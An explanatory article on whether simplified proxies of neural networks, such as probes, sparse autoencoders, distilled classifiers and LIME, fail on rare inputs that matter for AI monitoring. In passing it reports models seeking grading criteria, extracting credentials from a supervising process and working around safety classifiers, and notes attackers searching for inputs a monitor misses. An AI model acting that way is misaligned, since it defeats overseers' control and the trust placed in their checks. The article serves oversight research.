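# Do simplified models of neural networks fail on the rare inputs and behaviours that matter most for safety?

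## Four kinds of simplified model and how their fidelity is measured

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers what the network will do next. People who have to understand or monitor a network (the full model) therefore often study a simpler substitute, called a proxy. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a common approach in which researchers replace the original model with a version that has fewer features, and hope that what they learn from it will help them predict the original in unfamiliar situations. Whether it does depends on the proxy's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the full model on a stated set of inputs and by a stated measure.

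Suppose a company uses a large network to judge whether requests to its chatbot are harmful. The network is too slow to read every request, so engineers train a small network to reproduce its verdicts and use that instead. On a log of a million requests, the two networks agree 99% of the time, which leaves 10,000 disagreements. These may be borderline cases on which the large network was itself nearly undecided. But if the log contains 100 serious attempts to get help with a weapon, the small network could have judged all of them harmless and still agreed with the large one 99% of the time.

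### The four proxies

The small network in that example is a distilled student: a network, usually smaller, trained to reproduce the outputs of another network, its teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. A network that sorts inputs into classes computes a raw score zᵢ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

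pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1. Training then adjusts the student so as to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q on the same inputs:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ · (log pⱼ − log qⱼ)

The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The student learns from all the probabilities because even the small ones carry information. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW, which has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. At a temperature of 1, the difference between a probability of one in a million and one in a billion hardly affects the training objective. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the temperature for both networks during training, which makes the small probabilities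 larger, and set it back to 1 when the student is in use.

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) applies distillation to oversight, training student models to screen text for hazards on ordinary processors. A larger safety model, the teacher, labels each training text as safe or unsafe and assigns it to one of seven categories, and the students learn to reproduce those labels. This is a simpler form of distillation, in which the students are trained on the teacher's labels without the probabilities behind them.

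A local linear explainer has a narrower aim. It approximates the full model around one input only, in order to explain one decision. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain why a classifier put a document in a certain class, LIME makes many copies of the document with random words deleted, runs the full model on every copy, and fits a linear model g that predicts the full model's output f from the words that remain. The fit minimises a weighted sum of squared errors over the copies:

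Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words remain in z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words that g may use, so that a person can read the result. For images, patches of similar pixels replace words.

The method is useful for reviewing a model before anyone relies on it. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a support vector machine (not a neural network) that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. That figure alone would have given a reviewer no reason to object. But LIME's explanation of one decision showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the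 atheism class.

The linear probe works on the inside of the full model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a linear classifier on such activations. It computes a score

s = w·x + b

from an activation x, and a logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training picks the weights w and the offset b that best separate labelled examples, and an alarm goes off when the probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the technique for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers, since they take readings at many places in a network without influencing it.

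In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest of these probes averages w·x over all the tokens in a prompt. The team's findings shaped the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini model. A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model already computes, whereas having a second language model read every request could double the cost.

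Unlike the other proxies, a probe imitates a human label, not the full model. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts for the Gemini probes, and a probe could match those labels perfectly without predicting how Gemini would answer. A probe's fidelity is therefore its accuracy on the label. A probe may miss something because the activations lack the information or hold it in a form that no linear score can pick out, or because the labelled examples were too narrow or wrong. Sometimes the label concerns the model's own state. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model) describes probes for signs that the model represented its situation as a test without stating this. People supplied this distinction too, by contrasting sets of prompts.

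With a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, nobody has to name the concept beforehand. An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The first line converts the activation x into a long list of strengths z, with ReLU setting every negative value to zero. Each entry of the list is a latent, and each latent has its own direction in the dictionary. The second line adds up the active directions, scaled by their strengths, to give the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

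‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

that is, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength of the latents, with λ setting the balance between the two. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents; their largest SAE, which they trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4, had 16 million latents.

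Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, which often share a recognisable subject. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are valuable because they can reveal concepts that nobody thought to specify, although simpler methods tend to be better at detecting a concept specified in advance. Anthropic used an SAE partly for discovery on Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff picked out latents related to deception, unsafe behaviour, cheating on training tasks and several other concerns, and added others they had come across while reading transcripts. They sampled transcripts from training and flagged those on which a latent's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Software then grouped and filtered the results, and people read the most concerning groups. In one flagged transcript,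 the model searched a file system for the criteria by which its work would be graded while a latent that Anthropic had labelled "strategic manipulation" was active.

### How fidelity is measured

The obvious measure of a distilled student's fidelity is output agreement, the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the same top answer. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) reports it together with the average KL divergence, which also reflects differences among the less likely answers. The paper keeps both separate from accuracy, since each time a student is right where its teacher is wrong, its accuracy rises but its fidelity falls.

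Two networks can also agree often when neither has learned from the other, simply because both are often correct. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained networks with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% network can agree with the 95% network on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% network must agree with it on at least 70%. To check how much of a student's agreement comes from its teacher, they train a second student on an unrelated teacher and test whether it agrees with the first teacher just as often. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* keeps the teacher away from the test set, because scores based on the teacher's labels would measure agreement with the teacher rather than accuracy.

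A local linear explainer has a built-in measure of fidelity, its weighted error on the altered copies it makes of the input. This measures what Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity, which they note does not imply fidelity elsewhere. Even close to the original input, the full model may be too nonlinear for any linear model to fit well, but a high error on the copies indicates when this happens.

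SAEs call for a different kind of measure, because what they reproduce is an activation. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that survives the reconstruction:

1 − (Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than guessing the average every time. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) is one of many papers to report it. The weakness of the measure is that it weighs errors by their size and takes no account of what they do to the full model's output.

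Researchers therefore also run the full model, replace the activation x with x̂ partway through, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses this increase in loss as its main measure, and the results do not always follow explained variance. The paper explains that a small error in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, can raise the loss a lot, while a fairly large error in one layer's output may barely change it.

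The choice of scale makes a surprising difference here. One common score, loss recovered, places the spliced model between two reference points, the loss of the intact model and the loss after someone has set the activation to zero:

(loss with reconstruction − loss with zeros) / (intact loss − loss with zeros)

The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues reached 98.2% on this score. With the same SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget. Even a poor reconstruction can score highly because the score's baseline sets the residual stream to zero, which severely damages the model's predictions. For this reason, Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison by computing budget.

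None of these numbers measures whether the latents are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one active at a time, could reconstruct its input perfectly and explain nothing, and they treat good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses "quality" to mean how well latents match meaningful concepts.

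The usual summary for probes and other detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random true case above a random harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an overseer needs one to decide which cases to flag, and two error rates then matter. The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the detector misses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A detector can have an AUROC of 1 and a false negative rate of 100%. This happens if, for example, harmless requests score between 0.1 and 0.3, a new type of attack always scores 0.4, and the alarm threshold is 0.5.

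Where to set the threshold depends on how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks, and 2 on false alarms over legitimate security questions. These weights make sense for a public service, where attacks are rare and ordinary users numerous. But they also allow a threshold to score fairly well overall while missing a fair number of attacks.

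Nearly all of these measures are averages: agreement over inputs, explained variance over activations, spliced loss over tokens, and AUROC over pairs of cases. The false negative rate has the advantage of excluding the harmless majority, but it still averages over attacks, so a common type of attack counts for more than a rare one. Measuring fidelity on a particular group of inputs requires computing the measure on that group separately. The fidelity gap is the difference between a proxy's fidelity on ordinary inputs and its fidelity on a rare or unfamiliar group.

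### What "the tail" can mean

People who worry about proxies often say that they fail "in the tail", and the phrase covers at least three different things.

A rare input is of a kind that seldom occurs in the data used to fit the proxy, such as a request in a little-used dialect. The data contain a few examples, though perhaps too few for the proxy to learn from. An unfamiliar input comes from a different distribution than the data, which may contain no examples of it. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on much longer ones, with the harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

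Unfamiliarity does not guarantee failure. Hinton and colleagues once removed every handwritten 3 from the images used to train a student. The student went on to misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and only 14 after they adjusted a single number, its general readiness to answer "3". It had evidently picked up a good deal about threes from the probabilities that the teacher gave to other digits. (They did choose the adjustment by its effect on the test images themselves, which flatters the result somewhat.)

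A rare behaviour is something the full model seldom does, and the input that leads to it may be ordinary. In one session that Anthropic describes, a user asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the signed result. The model lacked the signing credentials, and after the user insisted, it tried to extract them from the memory of the process supervising it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

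None of the three means "dangerous". The enormous prompts of harmless code were unfamiliar to the Gemini probes, while the probes' training data contained plenty of requests like a blunt one for instructions on attacking a database. Most questions in little-used dialects are innocent. A model's rare behaviours include harmless oddities as well as attempts to get around a safeguard, and Anthropic judged that even Mythos 5.1's workarounds were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own. Evidence that a proxy does badly on rare inputs is therefore not enough to show that it does badly on the ones an overseer fears.

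### Three claims

The concern about proxies has three versions, which differ in strength. The weakest is that a proxy is less faithful on rare or unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary ones. Testing this requires applying the same measure to the same proxy on both groups of inputs and looking for a fidelity gap.

A stronger claim is that an overseer who sees only the usual averages has no warning of the gap. This is partly a claim about what people choose to report, because a large gap does little harm if they also report the group's own figure.

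The strongest claim is that fidelity is lowest on the behaviours that oversight most needs to catch, such as deception or acting on a hidden trigger. Because this claim is about danger as well as rarity, a study testing it has to compare dangerous cases with harmless ones that are equally rare or unfamiliar. Otherwise, rarity alone could explain any gap in fidelity.

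## What theory predicts about rare inputs

A proxy's overall error is a weighted average of its errors on different groups of inputs. Suppose that one group makes up a share p of all inputs. If E is the average error over everything, E₁ the error on the group and E₂ the error on the rest, then

E = p · E₁ + (1 − p) · E₂

Since an error cannot be negative, the last term is at least zero, and so

E₁ ≤ E / p

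This limit weakens as the group gets rarer. If a student disagrees with its teacher on 1% of all inputs and the group makes up 0.5% of all inputs, E/p is 2, which rules nothing out because a disagreement rate cannot exceed 1. The student could disagree with the teacher on every input in the group, which would account for half of the overall 1% and leave a disagreement rate of about 0.5% on everything else. An overseer who knows only the overall disagreement rate would need it to be 0.05% or less to be sure that the student fails on at most a tenth of the group.

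Squared error is not capped at 1, so the group's squared error could be 200 times the average. For unfamiliar inputs, p is zero and the bound no longer applies.

The hidden error matters more if these inputs become more common. If they grow from 0.5% of traffic to 20%, overall disagreement could rise from 1% to just over 20% even if neither network changes. High overall accuracy can also hide a failure to predict rare behaviours. For instance, a proxy that predicted that Mythos 5.1 never worked around safety checks would be right on more than 99.99% of monitored completions.

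All of this holds regardless of how the proxy works, but how close a particular proxy comes to the limit depends on its training objective and training data.

### How a sparse autoencoder divides its latents

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so if the activations contain more concepts than that, some concepts go without. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out which ones. They treat an activation as a sum of features, each active on a fraction pᵢ of the data, and assume that each latent serves only one feature. Training an SAE with N latents then amounts to choosing how many latents nᵢ each feature gets, so as to minimise

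Σᵢ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Σᵢ nᵢ = N

Lᵢ is the SAE's loss when feature i is active. In the simplest case, a feature is either off or on at a fixed strength. Its loss is 1 if it has no latent. One latent reconstructs it perfectly, which leaves only the sparsity penalty λ. Adding that latent therefore reduces the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is the probability that the feature is active. This reduction is largest for the most common features, so the best solution for an SAE with N latents gives one to each of the N most frequent features and none to the rest.

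If a million concepts had frequencies proportional to 1/rank, the tenth most common would occur a tenth as often as the most common. The sum of 1/rank over the first n concepts is roughly ln n + 0.577, which is 9.79 for 10,000 concepts and 14.39 for a million. An SAE with 10,000 latents would therefore cover 68% of occurrences but only 1% of the concepts. An SAE with 100,000 latents would cover 84% of occurrences and 10% of the concepts.

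These percentages are sensitive to how quickly frequency falls with rank. Michaud and colleagues measured how often the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs were active. Frequency was inversely proportional to rank to the power of 0.57 in one SAE and 0.74 in the other, a slower fall than in the example. If a million concepts followed those curves, 10,000 latents would cover only about 14% to 29% of occurrences. But latents may not correspond to concepts one for one, so the curves are weak evidence about how often concepts occur.

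The ordering by frequency also depends on every feature being equally strong. Squared error grows with the square of a feature's strength. Leaving the sparsity penalty aside, if one concept is 100 times rarer than another but 10 times as strong, a latent for either would reduce the average error equally. An SAE might therefore recover a rare concept that the full model represents strongly.

More rare features could be missed than in the simple case if some common features have several dimensions, with values lying on a circle, for example. Adding latents can make the reconstruction of a circle more accurate, so training may keep adding them to a common circular feature while rarer features have none. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents in which the most frequent feature kept taking up latents in this way, and the SAE found only 3 million features. They are unsure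 whether real SAEs do the same. When they trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points varied in strength as well as direction, which they consider more realistic, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension.

The allocation model comes closer than the E/p bound to predicting failure on rare concepts, and Michaud and colleagues note that it fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency. But the model assumes that the directions of different features are at right angles to one another, which they acknowledge is untrue of real activations.

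### How far a linear explanation reaches

The simplest local linear explainer is the tangent, which matches the full model f in value and slope at one input x₀:

g(x) = f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀) · (x − x₀)

If the slope of f changes at a rate of at most β, then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ (β/2) · ‖x − x₀‖²

so the possible error grows with the square of the distance. Take f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1. Its slope is 2x, which makes β equal to 2, and its tangent at 0 is the flat line g(x) = 0. At a distance of 0.1 the tangent is off by 0.01. At a distance of 1 it is off by 1, the full range of the function.

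For a real network, β is usually unknown. A ReLU network generally has no finite β, because its slope jumps at the boundaries between regions. The tangent is exact inside a region, but this bound gives no guarantee beyond the boundary. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a local explanation constrains a function elsewhere if the function's gradients are smooth and bounded. If the function could be any polynomial, the explanation constrains nothing, because for any finite set of other points, some polynomial passes through them all and matches the explanation at x₀.

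LIME fits its line to many altered copies of the input rather than to a single slope, so the E/p arithmetic applies again among those copies. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021) gives a constructed case in which LIME's boundary ends up close to the majority group's.

Perhaps a better explainer would avoid the problem. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that no choice of explainer can do so in general. They first show that eight popular methods, including LIME, all fit a linear model to the full model around an input, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and the way they measure error. Let d be the best worst-case error that any linear model g can achieve over the whole input space:

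d = min over g of (max over x of the error between f and g)

Their "no free lunch" theorem is that however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least d. The explanation is itself a linear model, so its error must reach d at some point, and one can choose a neighbourhood that includes that point. In the x² example, d is 0.125 because the best possible line stays within 0.125 of the curve everywhere. The largest error of the tangent at 0 is well above that.

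The theorem guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists but does not show where it is. It could consist of rare but important inputs, or of inputs that nobody will ever submit. Han and colleagues also worry that LIME's line may overfit a small number of altered copies because, to their knowledge, its implementations do not hold any back for validation. The line would then look more faithful than it is, even locally.

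### Directions that the training data leave open

A probe can fit every labelled example while some of its weights remain untested. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, and that in the training data the second is always zero. Harmful requests sit at (1, 0) and harmless ones at (−1, 0). A probe with no offset computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and raises an alarm when s is positive. Because x₂ is zero throughout, w₂ has no effect. Probes with weights (1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, −2) give identical scores on the training data and on any amount of test data of the same kind.

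Suppose a harmful request in an unfamiliar form produces the activation (1, 1). The three probes score it 1, 3 and −1, so the third probe misses it. Another harmful request, with activation (−0.5, 1), scores −0.5, 1.5 and −2.5, so only the second probe catches it. But the second probe would also wrongly flag a harmless request at (−1, 1).

In practice, training tends to leave w₂ at or near zero. Gradient descent only adds multiples of the training activations to the weights, so w₂ stays at zero if it starts there, and the usual penalty on large weights pushes it towards zero otherwise. The trained probe therefore typically does not respond to the new direction. It works well enough if the old direction still indicates harm, but fails when only the new one does. Real activations have thousands of entries. With 1,000 labelled examples and activations of length 4,000, the training data leave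 at least 3,000 directions unconstrained, so a small test on unfamiliar prompts can be more informative than a large one on familiar prompts.

Distilled students have a similar gap. Their training objective sums the KL divergence between teacher and student over the transfer data, which are the inputs engineers have run the teacher on. Disagreement on any other input does not add to the loss, so any agreement there comes from generalisation.

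*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) proves what the student learns when teacher and student are both linear classifiers and the student's weights start at zero. Here n is the number of transfer inputs and d is now the number of entries in each. If n is less than d, the student learns only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the directions spanned by the transfer inputs. If n is at least d, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly, provided the inputs are drawn from a distribution that varies in every direction.

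If the teacher's weights are (2, −3) and every transfer input lies on the horizontal axis, the student learns the weights (2, 0). At the input (1, 2), the teacher's score is 2 − 6 = −4 and the student's is 2, so they give opposite answers. Adding a single transfer input away from the axis is enough for the student to recover (2, −3), and the two classifiers then agree on every possible input. One input is enough because each of the teacher's probabilities determines an exact score, whereas a label would determine only the score's sign.

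Real students are nonlinear and often much smaller than their teachers, and they may fail to learn from even the examples they receive. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, trained language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on solutions to maths problems written by two larger models. For each problem, they chose either the solution the student was most likely to have written itself or the one it was least likely to have written. After five passes through the data, the largest student scored 93% on test problems when trained on the unlikely solutions and 92% when trained on the likely ones. The smallest scored 44% with the unlikely solutions and 58% with the likely ones. The problems were the same in both cases, so this is not a test of rare inputs, but it suggests that adding unusual cases to the transfer data may be of little use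 if the student is too small to learn from them.

### How many clean tests are enough

Could an overseer simply test the proxy until any serious failures show up? If it fails on a randomly drawn input with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a failure rate above p with 95% confidence requires that chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

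Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a failure. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million, and more if any test fails. Large services receive millions of queries quickly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query will produce one a day on average if it receives a million queries a day.

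The 3/p rule is much easier to satisfy for a group of inputs that the overseer can identify. About 30 clean tests on inputs from the group are enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% there. If the group makes up 0.5% of all traffic, collecting 30 such inputs by random sampling would take about 6,000 draws, but someone who knows what to look for can collect or write them directly. Failures that nobody has thought of remain the main difficulty. The rule also applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests, so 3 million clean results on last year's requests place no limit on failures under a new kind of attack.

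### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Low-probability estimation is an attempt to get around the sampling limit. Someone who draws n samples will almost always see zero cases of an event much rarer than 1/n, whether its probability is one in ten billion or far smaller. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, set out this problem and look for methods that can tell such cases apart.

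The experiments used small language models with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of random text. The rare event was the model picking a particular token as the most likely next one. For the tokens selected, this event had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running each model on more than 4 billion inputs for each kind of text. Each method was then allowed only 65,536 runs.

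Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by drawing inputs from an altered distribution that makes the event more common. To correct for this, it multiplies each result by the ratio of the input's original probability to its altered one. It still has to find inputs that trigger the event. Activation extrapolation avoids that search by fitting a simple distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and estimating the probability from that distribution's tail. The main version splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as though they were independent, so n activations yield n² artificial ones. Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

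Activation extrapolation fits a simple model to ordinary cases and then uses it in the tail, so its errors are evidence about whether simplified models fail on rare inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found on the same benchmark that the recombining method tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling often returned zero for those tokens. Their own method splits the path to the event into stages and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each stage to the next. Its estimates were centred closer to the truth but more scattered, and they traced some severe underestimates to errors in the tails of a fitted distribution of activations. In this setting, simplified models erred in the tail in both directions.

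Newer work estimates probabilities without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) uses only a network's weights to calculate how a distribution of inputs changes through each layer. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, this method estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695 with a relative error below 30%. However, the networks had random weights, and according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training introduces structure that the method would need to track but does not yet.

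Methods for full-scale language models target events that are less rare. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with a version of the model that they have pushed towards harmful answers, and need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They also show that testing only one answer per question can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test set. In extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

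These methods estimate how often the full model produces a rare behaviour, not whether a simplified model would reproduce it. But they could also estimate the frequency of rare disagreements between the two models, which would directly measure the simplified model's fidelity on rare inputs.

### From possible failure to expected failure

The E/p bound is an upper limit, and the lower limit is usually zero. A student that disagrees with its teacher on 1% of inputs might make all its errors on common borderline cases and none on the rare group. Similarly, the untested weight w₂ might happen to be right. Concluding that a proxy *will* fail on rare inputs requires a further premise, such as that it has too little capacity to cover everything or that rare inputs are harder to imitate. The allocation model provides such a premise for SAEs. The other results mostly do not, so experiments are needed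 to determine whether those proxies fail.

A proxy that has captured the full model's rule should do no worse on rare inputs than on common ones. Phuong and Lampert's student is the clearest example, because training on a handful of varied inputs is enough for it to match the full model exactly on every input. Han and colleagues identify a similar exception to their theorem. When the full model is linear, d is zero, and a good enough local fit can recover the model over the whole input space. They propose this recovery as a basic check that any explainer should pass. Hinton's student could read most handwritten threes after training without any, which suggests that something similar can happen in nonlinear networks.

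Agreement on ordinary inputs cannot show that a proxy uses the right rule. The three probes with different values of w₂ were indistinguishable on the training distribution and differed only on inputs off the axis. Evidence about rare inputs therefore has to come from cases where the candidate rules disagree.

Designers can also decide where the errors fall. In the allocation model, suppose each concept has an importance cᵢ by which training multiplies its loss. Latents then go to the concepts with the largest cᵢpᵢ. In the 1/rank example with 10,000 latents, the concept at rank 500,000 needs an importance of just over 50 to displace the one at rank 10,000, which occurs 50 times as often. The SAE's average reconstruction then gets slightly worse, because the error has moved from a rare concept to a more common one. The same weighting works for students. Giving the inputs in a 0.5% group a weight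 of 50 raises their share of the total weight from 0.5% to about 20%.

This kind of weighting requires someone to say which cases matter. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) avoids this requirement with a "tilted" loss, which gives extra weight to whatever the SAE currently reconstructs worst. No weighting can help with inputs that are missing from the data. But if a rare group is in the data, the proxy's poor fidelity on it may be due to the choice of objective as much as to a limit on what the proxy could have learned.

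This mathematics does not account for whether an input is dangerous, but rare failures matter more when someone is searching for them. An attacker who can test requests against a proxy needs to find only one that it misses and can then send that request repeatedly, so its rarity in ordinary traffic no longer offers protection. Against such an attacker, the worst case that the theory permits is a better guide than the average.

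## Controlled experiments on small transformers

Friedman and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether simplified models match the original network less closely on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on artificial data, then simplified each network and compared the simplified version with the original. Because the data was artificial, they knew which inputs were new to the network and the right answer to every input.

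### The bracket-matching task

The data are strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}, from a family called the Dyck languages. The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed, so ([]){} reaches a depth of 2. Friedman and colleagues generated 200,000 training strings from a language with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10.

The network reads a sentence from left to right and predicts the next bracket at each position. To predict a closing bracket, it has to find the most recent bracket that is still open and match its type. Only closing brackets at least 10 positions after the brackets they close count towards the score.

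Friedman and colleagues used three kinds of test sentence. The first had a familiar structure, meaning that the training data contained the same sequence of openings and closings with different bracket types. For example, ([]) and {()} have the same structure. The second had a structure that never occurred in training, and they divided these sentences into those of up to 32 brackets and longer ones. The third tested whether the network could handle deeper nesting, using sentences from a version of the language that allows a depth of 20.

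The network had two layers and internal vectors with only 32 entries. Friedman and colleagues trained it three times from different random starting points. It reached perfect accuracy on familiar structures, nearly perfect accuracy on new ones, and about 75% on deeper sentences.

Each layer had one attention head, the component that lets a position in the sentence draw information from earlier positions. The head computes a query vector q for the current position and a key vector k for each position it can look at. Position j then receives a share of the attention equal to

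aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ)

The head in the first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position. The head in the second layer used this depth to find the most recent open bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second-layer head and left the rest of the network unchanged.

### Three ways to simplify an attention head

Two of the simplifications depend on data. Friedman and colleagues ran 1,000 training sentences through the network and collected the key and query vectors. The first method, singular value decomposition (SVD), finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of these vectors' total squared length. Keeping only the first few directions, called singular vectors, gives a head with far fewer dimensions. The second method, clustering, sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of its group.

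The third simplification, one-hot attention, needs no data. It gives all of the attention to the position with the highest score, whereas the original head would spread some of it over other positions.

Each method produces a complete working network, so its predictions can be compared directly with the full model's. With just four of the 32 dimensions, the SVD proxy's predictions matched the full model's nearly 100% of the time on familiar structures. On new structures, they differed considerably from the full model's, which were still almost always right. Clustering produced the same pattern, so both proxies made the full model look worse at generalising than it was.

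One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It was faithful to the full model on familiar and new structures, but slightly more accurate than the full model on deeper sentences. The full model sometimes gave the most attention to the right bracket but still answered wrongly because it gave too much attention to others. One-hot attention removes this error. This mismatch is more worrying for an overseer because the simplified model succeeds on inputs where the full model fails.

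The gap between the results on familiar and new structures reflects the difference between short, easy sentences and ordinary ones at least as much as the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The paper's appendix shows that the familiar structures had at most 30 brackets, whereas training sentences were typically much longer. Friedman and colleagues also drew a fresh sample from the training distribution. Almost every sentence in it had a new structure, because long structures rarely repeat (there are about 35 million ways to nest 16 pairs of brackets). The results on this sample were nearly identical to those on the long sentences with new structures, so an overseer who had tested the proxy on an ordinary held-out sample would have seen the problem. Only the deeper sentences are a clear case of unfamiliar input.

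### What the simplified heads leave out

On deeper sentences, a proxy with eight dimensions did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, which the full model often handled correctly. At shallower depths, the two made similar mistakes, usually attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. Friedman and colleagues trace these mistakes to how the head represents depth. Its keys and queries strongly encode whether the depth is odd or even, but distinguish less clearly between depths of 6 and 8, for example.

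An invented example shows how a simplification can lose the finer distinction. The first coordinate of each vector encodes whether the depth is odd or even, and the second encodes the exact depth. The query is (10, 1), the key of the correct bracket is (10, 1), and the key of a bracket two levels away is (10, −1). The scores are 101 and 99, so the correct bracket gets 88% of the attention. The second coordinate makes up about 1% of each vector's squared length, so SVD drops it first. Both scores are then 100, and the head gives the two brackets equal attention.

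Friedman and colleagues essentially argue that simplification keeps the features the network represents most strongly, which may be enough on easy inputs, and drops weaker features the network needs to generalise. They cite evidence that a feature's strength depends partly on how common the feature is in the training data and how hard it is to compute. A rare feature could therefore be weak even if it is important. They suggest that something similar may happen in pruned image classifiers, which lose accuracy mainly on atypical images.

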